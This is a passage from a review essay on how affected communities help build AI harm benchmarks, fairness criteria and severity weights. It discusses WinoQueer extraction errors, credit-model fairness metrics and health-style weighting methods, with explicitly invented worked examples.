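GPT-3.5's wording matched a human coder's exactly for 5.4% of the WinoQueer predicates and 18.1% of the WinoSemitism ones. Two people summarizing the same answer would often choose different words too, so the researchers' error analysis is more informative. They read everything GPT-3.5 had extracted and sorted it by type of error. For WinoQueer, 38% was correct and another 22% needed only a grammatical fix. In 31% of cases, the stereotype wasn't in the answer, and in 6% GPT-3.5 had extracted the opposite of what the person wrote. It did better on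 the Jewish survey, but fewer than half of its extractions were correct and nearly 20% had no basis in the answers.

Some of these errors turned victims into perpetrators. Lesbian respondents had described strangers catcalling them, but GPT-3.5 produced the benchmark sentence "Lesbians catcall others". Nearly 30% of its extractions for lesbians were reversed like this. Other extractions left out the end of the stereotype, shortening "Jews control the US government" to "Jews control". The invented stereotypes were harder to spot because they were plausible. GPT-3.5 repeatedly produced a few familiar ones, such as "are promiscuous", whether or not the respondent had mentioned them. A test built this way might look fine to a reader, but it would measure the model's existing associations with the group instead of what people had reported.

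The errors also changed the results. Felkner and colleagues built a second version of each benchmark from GPT-3.5's extractions and tested the 20 models on both versions. For WinoSemitism, scores on one version explained 73% of the variation in scores on the other. For WinoQueer, they explained only 14%, so a developer looking for the least biased model could easily have chosen a different one depending on the version used.

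GPT-3.5 is very old, and a current model would probably make far fewer of these mistakes. Someone should rerun the test, preferably with a second human coder working separately, to show how much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between coders. Respondents could also check the phrase extracted from their own answer before it goes into the benchmark. This would catch errors by human coders as well, and take each person only a minute or two.

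### Harms that don't fit in a sentence

Some of the new biases that Dutch respondents reported didn't fit any template, so Beuk and Spanakis had to leave them out. Many other harms don't involve stereotyped sentences, and researchers need a more open format, such as a discussion, to find them.

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 16 queer people audited four imaginary but realistic systems: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, and a project that pays workers to label hateful content. Each group of four spent 30 minutes on one system. Their worksheet divided harms into content (what the system produces), conduct (what behavior it enables), contact (which connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms people have to accept).

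The groups identified several harms that a test of sentences can't detect. The free chatbot could use what someone says about coming out to target them with ads, including ads for conversion therapy. The filter might remove pictures of drag performers and cut young people off from the only queer community they have. Workers in countries that criminalize homosexuality couldn't complain about their conditions without outing themselves. The group looking at the therapy chatbot also noted that a flawed chatbot may be better than nothing for someone with no safe access to a sympathetic therapist.

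All four groups traced harms back to how the developers had defined the problem and collected the data. For example, the group that audited the image filter asked who had decided what "sexually explicit" means. A benchmark that examines only outputs would miss these causes. But the worksheet asked about these early stages directly, which Pranav and colleagues accept may have steered the groups toward the same answer. The participants were attending an AI conference and had backgrounds in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy, so the workshop is weak evidence of what other queer people would notice.

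An evaluator can also ask people what a good result looks like. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft project with three disability organizations: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature and one in the United States for people with dwarfism. A project lead at each organization worked on it three days a week for three months. The leads chose pictures that represented their community well, discussed the themes with members, and set out to collect 400 images with notes on why each one was good. They then rated about 300 AI-generated images per community from 1 to 5.

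Their comments show how much an outsider could miss. One AI image showed a teacher of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The project lead said that the teacher looked like a child in a uniform, and that people could easily fall off that kind of stool. The stools that people of short stature actually use fold up and have a second step. An ordinary check would have passed the image because it contained a teacher, a blackboard and a stool.

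The project leads had gaps in their knowledge too. The lead at the Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments had assumed that they didn't farm, and members from the city had worried that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes. The lead added farming to the collection after he visited rural areas and met many farmers with vision impairments, whom a single workshop in Nairobi would have left out.

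The positive approach spares people from looking at insulting pictures of themselves, and Thieme and colleagues removed clearly offensive images before the rating began. As a result, the ratings can't show how often the image generators produce such pictures, which is one of the main things a risk measure should capture. The ratings also can't show how much an organization's members agree, because only one project lead rated the images for each organization.

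### Harms that the data can't show

People sometimes name a harm that nobody can measure with the data available. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops about SPARRA, a tool that predicts whether someone in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. The workshops were part of the Participatory Harm Auditing project, led from the University of Glasgow. The researchers chose 12 participants from 96 applicants, giving priority to marginalized groups.

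The facilitators condensed the participants' concerns into seven harms, and the participants rated each for likelihood and impact. They were most worried that inaccurate scores for people with little access to resources could delay their diagnosis. They wanted to measure this using income or employment status, but SPARRA's data contains neither. An evaluator who started from the available data would probably never have tested for this harm, and someone has to collect new data before it can be tested this way.

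The participants found it harder to design the measurement. One of their ideas was to compare the average score of patients with little access to resources with the average for everyone else. But an accurate tool could fail this test. If 20% of poorer patients and 10% of other patients needed emergency admission, the tool would give poorer patients higher scores on average. A better test would compare the predictions for each group with what happened to its patients. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that participants need examples and definitions of metrics, which the participants themselves had asked for.

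For a project called Samiksha, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, researchers in India (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) interviewed five civil-society organizations that work on health, continuing until they heard nothing new. They drew themes from the interviews, such as maternal health and care for older people. Fifteen paid workers, all regular chatbot users, then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, and another was how to control diabetes without taking tablets. Questions like these reveal risks that a medical exam wouldn't, because the chatbot has to respond to a home remedy or a reluctance to take medicine.

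A group of 23 workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, then rated answers from three models, and the researchers had two language models rate the same answers. The AI ratings were a poor substitute for the workers' ratings, because nearly all were close to the maximum and they barely correlated with the human ones (about 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The human ratings also have a serious limit, because the workers judged accuracy by whether an answer seemed trustworthy based on general knowledge. A convincing but dangerous answer about diabetes could therefore get full marks. Hamna and colleagues decided against writing model answers, partly because health experts' time is expensive and partly because many of the questions have no single right answer. For questions about drugs and symptoms, though, a clinician should check the facts while community members judge whether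 the advice is clear and practical.

*UPDESH* (2025) has since used the same approach on a larger scale, collecting 4,399 questions in 11 languages on education, finance and law as well as health. Samiksha itself has grown to more than 20,000 questions, according to Karya, the organization that recruited its workers.

### Choosing from an expert list

Some projects that sound similar give people much less freedom to name harms. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) present what they call a participatory framework for anticipating harms early. They used GPT-4 to write short scenarios in which biased software affects someone in medical diagnosis or hiring. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students, mostly in computer science and similar subjects, each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' categories.

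When the scenario described a patient and a flaw in the model's design, 80% of responses included damage to health and well-being. For job applicants, the most common choice was usually a lost opportunity. These answers are sensible, but a designer could have guessed them. Respondents could only choose harms from a list, and most of the students were presumably imagining someone else's situation, which Dong and colleagues' experiments with welfare claimants suggest people do imperfectly. ECHO may still be useful as an inexpensive exercise for designers before there is a system to test, but it isn't a way to find out what affected people know.

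### The routine for patient-reported measures

Health researchers have a well-established method for turning people's accounts into a measure. To develop a questionnaire about pain or fatigue, for example, they interview patients until new interviews stop producing new themes. They draft questions from those themes, using patients' own words where they can. Then they show the draft to patients, who explain what they think each question means, how they would choose an answer and whether anything important is missing. The researchers revise the questions and test them again.

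The AI projects tend to do only part of this. WinoQueer gathered accounts from far more people than a typical interview study, but it describes the researchers checking the finished sentences themselves, not taking them back to respondents. Beuk and Spanakis did take the translated stereotypes back to the community, but only the people who suggested the 22 new ones confirmed that those were relevant. Samiksha's researchers stopped interviewing when they heard nothing new, but they were interviewing organizations, not patients. A proposal on the funding site Manifund comes closer to the full routine. Researchers at King's College London want to work with more than 100 street vendors, farm laborers and slum residents in India to list harms from language models, write tests for those harms and try the tests on existing models. They had no dedicated funding for the project when they posted the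 proposal.

Stopping when no new themes appear doesn't guarantee a complete list. Suppose one patient in ten would mention a particular harm. The chance that none of 20 randomly chosen patients mentions it is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

That risk is fairly small, but the chance of missing a harm that only one patient in a hundred would mention rises to 82%. With 295 people, it is about 5%. A large survey is therefore better at finding rare harms, while interviews are better at explaining them because the interviewer can ask what happened next. A sensible project would use both. Neither method will find a harm if the people who suffer it never see the invitation, however many others respond.

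The second half of the routine has to be adapted somewhat for AI. A patient answers the health questionnaire herself, so researchers mainly have to check that she understands it. In a benchmark the model answers, so evaluators have to check both that people find the items clear and that they agree a worse score means a worse experience. Evaluators could show respondents replies from a model with a better score and one with a worse score, without saying which is which, and ask which model they would rather use. If people had no preference, or preferred the model with the worse score, the benchmark would have failed to measure what it was meant to measure.

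### Does a community-made test find more than an expert-made one?

None of these projects ran a community-made test and an expert-made test on the same system and compared the results. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge this about their own audit. They can show that participants named harms consistent with earlier research, but not that a technical audit would have missed those harms.

A few of the studies came close. Felkner and colleagues compared human coding with GPT-3.5's, but both versions started from the same community survey. At Microsoft, two disability experts had reviewed AI-generated images from 662 prompts, and the team used the experts' results to decide which communities to approach. If the experts and the project leads had rated the same images, the project could have shown what each group missed.

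In the Dutch study, Beuk and Spanakis ran the models on just the 22 stereotypes that Dutch respondents had added, and the overall pattern resembled the one from the full test. So the additions made the list more complete without much changing the conclusion about which groups the models stereotype. Both sets of stereotypes came from LGBTQ+ people, which may be why the results were similar. All the items also use the same templates and formula, so they may share the same flaws.

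A proper comparison wouldn't be especially difficult. A city with a new welfare tool could recruit a team of claimants and a team of professional evaluators who have never claimed benefits, and pay both for the same number of hours. Suppose each team lists 20 harms, and 12 are on both lists. Each team has then found eight harms that the other missed, so the city can't tell which list is better by counting. It would need to find out which harms actually happen. After launch, interviewers could ask 500 applicants about all 28 harms, without knowing which team had suggested which. Analysts would check the office's records for harms that applicants can't see, such as unequal error rates.

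A third team, made up of claimants who also have training in evaluation, would help. The queer audit's participants had both technical knowledge and personal experience, so nobody can tell which led them to identify a particular harm. If the third team did no better than the professional evaluators, technical training would probably explain most of what people with both find. The interviewers should also ask applicants what else went wrong, because all three teams could miss the same harm.

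## What counts as failure: metrics defined by the people they concern

Once a harm is on the list, someone has to decide which results count as a failure. When a system scores applicants for credit or benefits, people most often test it for unfairness, and experts usually do so with a ready-made formula that compares two groups. Participants in the Scottish hospital workshops struggled to design such comparisons. Other researchers have given people more help and recorded what they came up with.

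### Two standard formulas, and a complaint that neither expresses

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether each applicant has good or bad credit. Demographic parity requires the model to predict good credit at the same rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid A=b)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is the applicant's group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who really have good credit ($Y=\text{good}$):

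$$P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid Y=\text{good}, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid Y=\text{good}, A=b)$$

The two can disagree about the same model, as these invented figures show.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Really have good credit | 60 | 160 |
| Predicted to have good credit | 50 | 130 |
| Both | 45 | 120 |
| Rate for demographic parity | 50/100 = 50% | 130/200 = 65% |
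| Rate for equal opportunity | 45/60 = 75% | 120/160 = 75% |

This model satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. The lender could achieve demographic parity by approving 15 more women. But if nine of them had good credit, the approval rate among women with good credit would rise to 54/60, or 90%, and the model would no longer satisfy equal opportunity.

Suppose the model marks down an applicant because she has no registered telephone. She thinks a phone has nothing to do with whether she will repay. She objects to what the model takes into account, but both formulas measure only its results. Comparing women with men won't reveal this penalty if both are equally likely to lack a phone. Even comparing people with and without phones might not. If those without phones have more savings, the model could approve both groups at the same rate, overall and among people with good credit,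 while still marking down everyone who lacks a phone.

Equal opportunity doesn't measure how the model treats people with bad credit. Some participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024) rejected it because they wanted a metric that covered everyone.

### From a notion in plain words to a working criterion

For *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, researchers from the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu asked 18 people for their own definitions of fairness in a credit model. None had trained or worked in AI, and 12 had taken out a loan. Eleven had master's degrees, so the group wasn't typical of the people lenders turn away.

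The model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature of an applicant a weight and adds them up to make a prediction. The researchers trained it on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 applicants by 20 features, such as savings, job, age and whether they have a registered telephone. Its predictions were right 76% of the time.

The researchers explained the data and the model to each participant individually, then asked what fairness meant to them. The participants answered in their own words before seeing any formulas, and they mostly worked out their answers by going through the features. Sixteen considered what biases the model might have, and 13 of these imagined themselves in other people's situations. Five drew on their own disadvantages, including one who said they had been rejected for being an immigrant. All 18 picked out features that needed attention, and 13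 divided a feature's values into groups to protect. One protected applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although experts who use this dataset usually protect only the young.

The researchers then used illustrated cards to explain eight standard metrics, and participants turned their notions into criteria. A criterion consisted of a metric and a threshold, the largest departure from a perfectly fair result that the participant would accept. The software had four modules:

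- **Existing metrics.** The participant chooses a feature, says which group to protect and picks one of the eight metrics.
- **Combined metrics.** The participant joins several metrics with "and" or "or", gives them weights, or names one to fall back on if the model can't meet another.
- **New outcome metrics.** The participant builds a conditional probability from menus, using the model's prediction, the applicant's real credit and any of the features.
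- **Rules about the process.** The participant says which features may affect the prediction, how much weight they may have and which must count for more than others.

If a participant had an idea the software couldn't express, they described or sketched it, and the researchers coded it on the spot. Participants then saw whether the model met their criteria. Thirteen also set priorities, for example by saying how many of their criteria a fair model had to meet.

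### One participant's metric

A 27-year-old man who worked in hardware manufacturing was concerned about foreign workers with bad credit who ask for short loans. He wanted the model to be as lenient with them as with other applicants in the same position:

$$P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid Y=\text{bad}, D \le 24, F=\text{yes}) = P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid Y=\text{bad}, D \le 24, F=\text{no})$$

Here $D$ is the length of the loan in months, and $F$ is whether the applicant is a foreign worker. (The paper's text describes these as loans within one year, but its formula goes up to 24 months.) Without the condition on length, this is a standard metric that experts call predictive equality. The condition can change the verdict, as in these invented figures for applicants with bad credit:

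| Length of loan | Foreign workers predicted good | Others predicted good |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 months | 6 of 40 (15%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Over 24 months | 24 of 60 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All loans | 30 of 100 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

The model satisfies predictive equality, at 30% for both groups. But on short loans it is half as lenient with foreign workers, and the participant's metric shows a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard metric does not show this gap because the model is more lenient with foreign workers on long loans, and the two differences cancel out.

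Every extra condition leaves fewer people to compare. With groups of 40 and 50, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the model treated both groups alike. In the Glasgow study, some of the groups that participants defined had nobody in them, so the software generated artificial applicants. This let participants see how their criterion worked, but the results are poor evidence of how a lender treats real applicants.

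### What the participants produced

The 18 participants created 47 criteria, between one and five each.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metric | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for people in unskilled jobs |
| Combined metrics | 8 | 6 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the prediction, and women and men get good predictions equally often |
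| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 | The metric for short loans above |
| Rule about the process | 18 | 12 | The lender trains the model without gender, foreign worker status or telephone |

The researchers count the last three kinds, 32 criteria in all, as the participants' own, but only 11 go beyond existing metrics and ideas. Eight of the others combine standard metrics. Three of the outcome metrics counted as new are the false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom the model wrongly predicts to have bad credit, which experts already use. Ten of the process rules exclude certain features, an old idea known as fairness through unawareness.

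The participants' choice of features was more distinctive. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 concerned features that the law doesn't protect, such as job type. An expert following the usual practice with this dataset would have checked only age, gender and perhaps foreign worker status.

Process rules would let the applicant without a phone state her complaint directly. But a rule against using gender can backfire, because a model trained without gender may still infer it from other features, and a lender that doesn't record gender can't calculate equal opportunity for women. One participant asked why a lender should collect such data at all, but conceded that it might be useful for statistics. Another ranked a process rule above a criterion based on accuracy, because the bank staff whose judgments the model had to match might have been biased themselves. This is also a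 good objection to equal opportunity, which relies on the same records.

Most thresholds fell between 0% and 20%. Sixteen participants used a single cutoff for each criterion, and two preferred several levels, such as "fair" and "partially fair".

Participants seemed to understand what they were doing. At the end, they averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts. They rated their overall workload at 7.0 out of 21, but that average includes physical effort, which hardly matters for work at a screen. Mental demand averaged 11.9, with individual ratings from 5 to 20. Participants took no test beforehand, and a researcher was there to explain everything, so the scores don't show that people could do this alone.

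The researchers influenced the results by picking the dataset, a model simple enough to explain, and the eight metrics on the cards. They told participants that the metrics were only examples, but no comparison group worked without the cards. They also wrote the code for ideas the software couldn't handle, including every rule that excluded a feature from training. Participants confirmed these versions, but nobody checked whether a different researcher would have turned the same words into the same formula.

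The researchers chose to score the process rules by the percentage the model obeyed, so a model that followed three rules out of five scored 60%, whichever two it broke. Someone who cares far more about gender than about telephones would want a different calculation. The exercise used a public dataset, so no lender had to act on any of the criteria.

### How the options affect what people seem to want

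In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to choose which features to check for unfairness, pair each with a metric and set a threshold. Participants could also describe their own metric, but the software couldn't calculate it. An earlier study by the same group offered fewer options.

The study was about fair outcomes, so the researchers excluded four people who thought fairness meant basing decisions on an applicant's ability to repay. They also excluded some answers from three others who wanted to remove features from the model. When participants in the later study could express such views, 12 out of 18 wrote rules about the process. Both samples are small, but evaluators who offer only outcome metrics could easily conclude that people care only about outcomes.

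The remaining 26 participants chose about six features each. Gender and foreign worker status were the most popular, with 21 people choosing each, and 15 chose telephone. Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features. Across 128 pairings of feature and metric, they most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires the prediction to stay the same when only that feature changes. Six people applied it to telephone, where it captures the complaint of the applicant without a phone.

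No participant chose demographic parity, which experts often use. Luo and colleagues see this as a possible mismatch between technical practice and what people expect. But in the later study, two participants included demographic parity in three of their combined criteria, so people may find it insufficient on its own.

Thresholds were strict. For the most common pairings with a standard metric, they averaged between 3.2% and 6%. Experts often allow a gap of 10%, or follow a legal rule of thumb that one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other's. (This isn't the same as a gap of 20 points: approval rates of 40% and 50% just satisfy it, with a gap of 10.)

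It is hard to know how seriously to take these low figures. None of the tasks made participants trade fairness against accuracy or the number of loans, so they could choose strict thresholds without giving up either. The test data also contained only 200 applicants. If a model gives everyone the same 70% chance of approval and an evaluator compares two groups of 100, the gap in approval rates will exceed three percentage points about 60% of the time by chance. A strict threshold therefore needs a much larger sample to avoid failing fair models.

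### People whom a recommender system ranks

Equal opportunity is hard to apply to recommender systems, which decide what to show people, because they have no record of who deserved to be shown. A lender, by contrast, can eventually find out who repaid.

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) worked with providers, the people whose posts or profiles recommender systems rank. In focus groups, social media creators and dating-app users described how the platforms had treated them unfairly. The researchers then helped them turn those experiences into fairness goals, definitions and metrics. For example, a dating-app user might define failure as a week in which nobody sees her profile. Measuring this requires only a count of views, not a judgment about who deserves attention. But the platform would have to supply the counts, and showing her profile more often may mean showing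 someone else's less.

Kiva, an American nonprofit, faces a similar conflict. Its website lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world, and recommends loans to these lenders. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), nine Kiva employees from five departments took part in three workshops. They discussed how to make search results fair for a new lender and how to choose loans for emails to existing lenders. They also proposed signs of whether Kiva was succeeding.

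The researchers sorted these indicators using organizational justice theory, which originally dealt with how employers treat employees.

| Kind of justice | What it asks | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Does the site portray people respectfully and communicate clearly? | Emotion in the borrower's photo; depth of information for lenders |
| Procedural | Is the process consistent and open? | Time left to fund a loan; share of lenders who search instead of relying on recommendations |
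| Distributive | Are the outcomes fair? | Risk to the lender against benefit to the borrower; people's own views of whether outcomes are fair |

The staff noticed things that a comparison of funding rates by country or gender would miss. One pointed out that lenders would probably favor a borrower with a large, clear photo of a smiling face. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. But most of the indicators are still only topics. "Depth of information," for example, has no formula yet and no threshold for failure. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues mainly want the indicators to help departments discuss trade-offs, and plan to put them on a staff dashboard.

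No lenders or borrowers took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, so they couldn't recruit them, and reaching borrowers in dozens of countries raised practical, linguistic and ethical problems. Employees spoke for both groups instead, which may have affected what they chose to measure. One of their most popular indicators was lender conversion, or how many lenders become regular users. Staff argued that this helps borrowers because returning lenders fund more loans. That may be true overall, but any platform would want to measure conversion, and it does little for a borrower whose own loan never gets funded. The study shows what Kiva's staff think is fair to borrowers. Since non-claimants misjudged what welfare claimants wanted, someone should check these indicators with borrowers before Kiva relies on them.

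### Whose risk gets a score

Courts in the United States use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Even if defendants helped choose a fairness metric for such a tool, it would still score only the danger they pose to others. *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that instead estimates the risk the federal sentencing system poses to the defendant, measured as the likelihood of an especially long sentence.

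No court records which sentences are especially long, so the tool needs two models. The researchers used about 57,000 federal sentences from 2016 and 2017, keeping a fifth of them for testing. The first model estimates the usual sentence from factors that judges may legally consider, such as the offense, the defendant's criminal record and the official guideline range. It also estimates how much sentences vary in similar cases. It flags a sentence $Y$ as especially long if

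$$Y > f(x) + 1.28 \times s(x)$$

$x$ stands for the legal factors, $f(x)$ is the expected sentence and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation. Using 1.28 puts the cutoff at the top 10% of a normal distribution. (The formula in the paper has the wrong sign, but the text makes the meaning clear.) If the expected sentence is 60 months and the standard deviation is 20, the cutoff is about 86 months, so the model flags a sentence of 90 months. If the standard deviation were 40, the cutoff would be about 111 months, and the model would not flag the same sentence.

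The second model predicts whether a defendant will get a flagged sentence, using only factors that should make no difference. These include the defendant's race, age and education, the court's location and the party of the president who appointed the judge. This model is a counterexample to the process rules in the credit study, because a rule banning race from every model would also ban this one, which uses race to warn people about discrimination.

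The tool's accuracy is modest. Its AUC on the test cases is 0.64, which means that, given a random case flagged for an especially long sentence and a random unflagged one, it assigns the flagged case the higher risk 64% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. About 6% of all test sentences were flagged, compared with roughly 12% in the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk, so nearly nine in ten of the defendants the tool labels high-risk don't get an especially long sentence. But by the field's standards, an AUC of 0.64 counts as "good", the same grade as widely used tools that score defendants. Meyer and colleagues argue that anyone who finds their tool too crude should apply the same objection to those tools.

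They built it to help defendants, but the paper describes no role for defendants in designing it. The team was two university researchers, the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union and the director of the Idaho Justice Project. They call it "highly undemocratic" for a group like theirs to make such choices for a public tool without wider deliberation.

Defendants might well dispute some of those choices. Defining "especially long" as the top 10% takes current American practice as the standard, so if nearly all sentences for an offense are too long, the tool flags only the longest of them. The tool also takes the recorded facts of the case as given, though there is evidence that prosecutors have adjusted drug weights to just above the level that triggers harsher treatment, especially for Black and Hispanic defendants. The first model would treat the resulting longer sentences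 as normal.

Agencies can also change a threshold to suit themselves. In an article about the project, Horowitz, Lum and colleagues say that during the pandemic the federal Bureau of Prisons changed the thresholds on its risk tool, which made fewer medically vulnerable prisoners eligible for release. Prisoners with a say over that threshold could have objected, but they would still have been arguing about their danger to the public rather than the urgent danger they faced in prison.

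The credit study had the same limit. Its participants wrote 47 criteria for a model that scores the risk a borrower poses to a lender. A loan can also harm the borrower, for instance if the repayments leave her unable to pay the rent. The dataset contained no record of such harm, so participants could not have measured it.

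## How bad each harm is: severity weights and disagreement

People who agree on which harms to count can still disagree about which tool is safer, because they also have to decide how much each harm matters. Suppose a welfare office is comparing two new screening tools. Tool A wrongly stops payments to 2% of applicants and triggers home visits to 10%. Tool B wrongly stops payments to 4% and triggers visits to 3%. If a stopped payment has a severity weight of 1 and a visit has a weight of $w$, the scores per 100 applicants are

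$$A: 2 + 10w \qquad B: 4 + 3w$$

If a visit has a weight of 0.4, A scores 6 and B scores 5.2, so B looks safer. If the weight is 0.1, A scores 3 and B scores 4.3, so A looks safer. The scores are equal at a weight of 2/7, or about 0.29. Compared with B, tool A spares two people a stopped payment but sends officials to seven more homes, so the choice depends on whether one stopped payment is worse than three and a half visits. The office can't look that up in its records, so it has to ask somebody.

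### Turning answers into weights

The simplest method is to have people rate each harm. Suppose a claimant chooses from five boxes, running from "not bad" to "extremely bad". She ticks the top box for a stopped payment and the second-lowest for a visit. If the office numbers the boxes 1 to 5, the visit's weight is 2/5, or 0.4, and B wins. If it numbers them 0 to 4, the same answers give a weight of 1/4, and A wins. Yu and colleagues address this problem by recommending that designers explain whether the steps on a severity scale are equal, grow rapidly or mark the point where harm becomes catastrophic.

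Another method is paired comparison, in which people simply say which of two harms is worse. This is easier than choosing a number, and it scales well. Twenty harms make 190 pairs, but each person can judge a dozen or so and an analyst can combine the answers. The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each harm $i$ a severity $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ judged worse than } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

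If 80% of people judge the stopped payment worse than the visit, then $0.8 = 1/(1+w)$, so the visit's weight is 0.25. Tool A then has the lower score, 4.5 against 4.75 for B. If 70% judge the payment worse, the weight is 0.43 and B has the lower score, 5.3 against 6.3. The tools tie at about 78%. If 80 out of 100 people surveyed judge the payment worse, the true share could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, which is too wide a range to show which tool is better. The office would need to survey roughly 1,250 people to tell 80% from 78%.

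A larger problem is that the odds of choosing a harm reflect how consistently people rank it as worse, which may have little to do with how much worse it is. Nearly everyone would agree that losing $101 is worse than losing $100, so the formula would give the $100 loss a weight close to zero, though the two losses are almost identical. This can't be fixed mathematically, because the same answers fit equally well if every severity in the formula is squared. In that version, 80% agreement gives the visit a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25, and B wins.

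To get from a ranking to amounts, the office needs to ask a question such as how many home visits would be as bad as one stopped payment. Someone who answers "five" gives a visit a weight 0.2 times that of a stopped payment. Such questions measure the right thing, but people find them hard, often give round numbers and sometimes refuse to make the trade. A sensible survey would use paired comparisons for most harms and a few trade-off questions to set the scale.

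Some researchers prefer to avoid numerical weights. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, rank harms by severity without estimating how far apart they are. They argue that numerical scores are often arbitrary, and note that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings. People may well find it easier to agree on a ranking, but a ranking isn't enough to choose between A and B, because weights of 0.1 and 0.4 both put a visit below a stopped payment yet lead to different choices of tool. Averaging the ranks into an index also reintroduces numerical weights, since it treats every step up the ranking as equally large.

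### What health researchers have learned

Health researchers have argued about severity weights for decades, because governments have to compare very different illnesses. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). A year with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as losing a fifth of a healthy year.

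In the 1990s, the study took its weights from panels of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed about 30,000 people, some in person or by phone in five countries and others online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. To turn these comparisons into a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers also asked some respondents to compare programs that save lives with programs that prevent illness.

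The descriptions strongly affected the weights. The first survey gave complete deafness a weight of about 0.03. After researchers rewrote the description and surveyed more people, the weight rose to about 0.2. Similarly, people will probably give a stopped payment a lower weight if the survey describes it as "a delay in benefits" than if it mentions eviction. Claimants could therefore improve the weights by helping to write the descriptions, even if other people answered the questions.

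Patients and the public often value the same condition differently. In a 1978 Canadian study, David Sackett and George Torrance used a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. Subtracting these values from 1 gives severity weights of 0.61 for the public and 0.44 for patients.

Patients may know things that others don't, such as how much of ordinary life continues. People who imagine an illness tend to think about what it takes away and forget that they would adapt. But adaptation can hide a loss, as with the farmers who grew up with the sheep restrictions. Later research found that people with colostomies valued life with one much more highly than the public did, while people whose colostomies had been reversed valued it about as the public did. Patients can also judge a condition to be worse than the public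 does, as with depression.

Letting affected people set the weights can therefore work against them, because a lower severity weight makes a harm look less worth preventing. If long-term claimants have got used to home visits and give them a low weight, an office could use that weight to justify more visits.

### Whose weights to use

Experts are one possible source of severity weights. They have seen many cases and know about consequences that people may not connect with the original harm. A housing adviser, for example, knows how often a missed payment leads to an eviction months later. But experts can know what follows from a harm without knowing how bad it is to live through.

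Affected people know best what each harm is like, and the argument that people who bear a risk should help define it applies most directly to them. But their weights can understate harms they have grown used to, and they have an interest in giving high weights to harms they want the office to fix. Former claimants would help with the first problem, as former patients do in health research.

England's health service relies on the public's valuations when it decides which treatments are worth their cost. The usual argument for asking the public is that it pays for the service and that anyone might need it one day. But the public has to imagine the harm, and non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' experiments misjudged what claimants would accept.

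These sources can answer different questions. Experts can describe what usually follows a stopped payment, and claimants can correct that description and say how bad the effects are. The public has a stronger case for setting the weights when the measure compares claimants' losses with the cost to taxpayers. If an office collects weights from both claimants and the public, it should calculate the scores with each set. If both sets favor the same tool, the office doesn't need to decide whose weights are right.

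### Do groups judge the same AI output differently?

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers chose an old model without safety filtering so that some replies would be offensive.

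Men rated replies as less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues describe the difference as 18%, which means 18% lower odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), not an 18% lower score. At that ratio, if 40% of women called a reply toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. But the researchers found no significant difference in toxicity ratings between Black and White participants, conservatives and liberals, or Germans and Americans.

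Disagreement within groups was much more striking. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.38 for toxicity ratings among both women and men. One woman's rating is therefore a poor guide to another woman's. The headline figure that people disagreed in 85% of cases is less informative, because it counts a difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" as disagreement.

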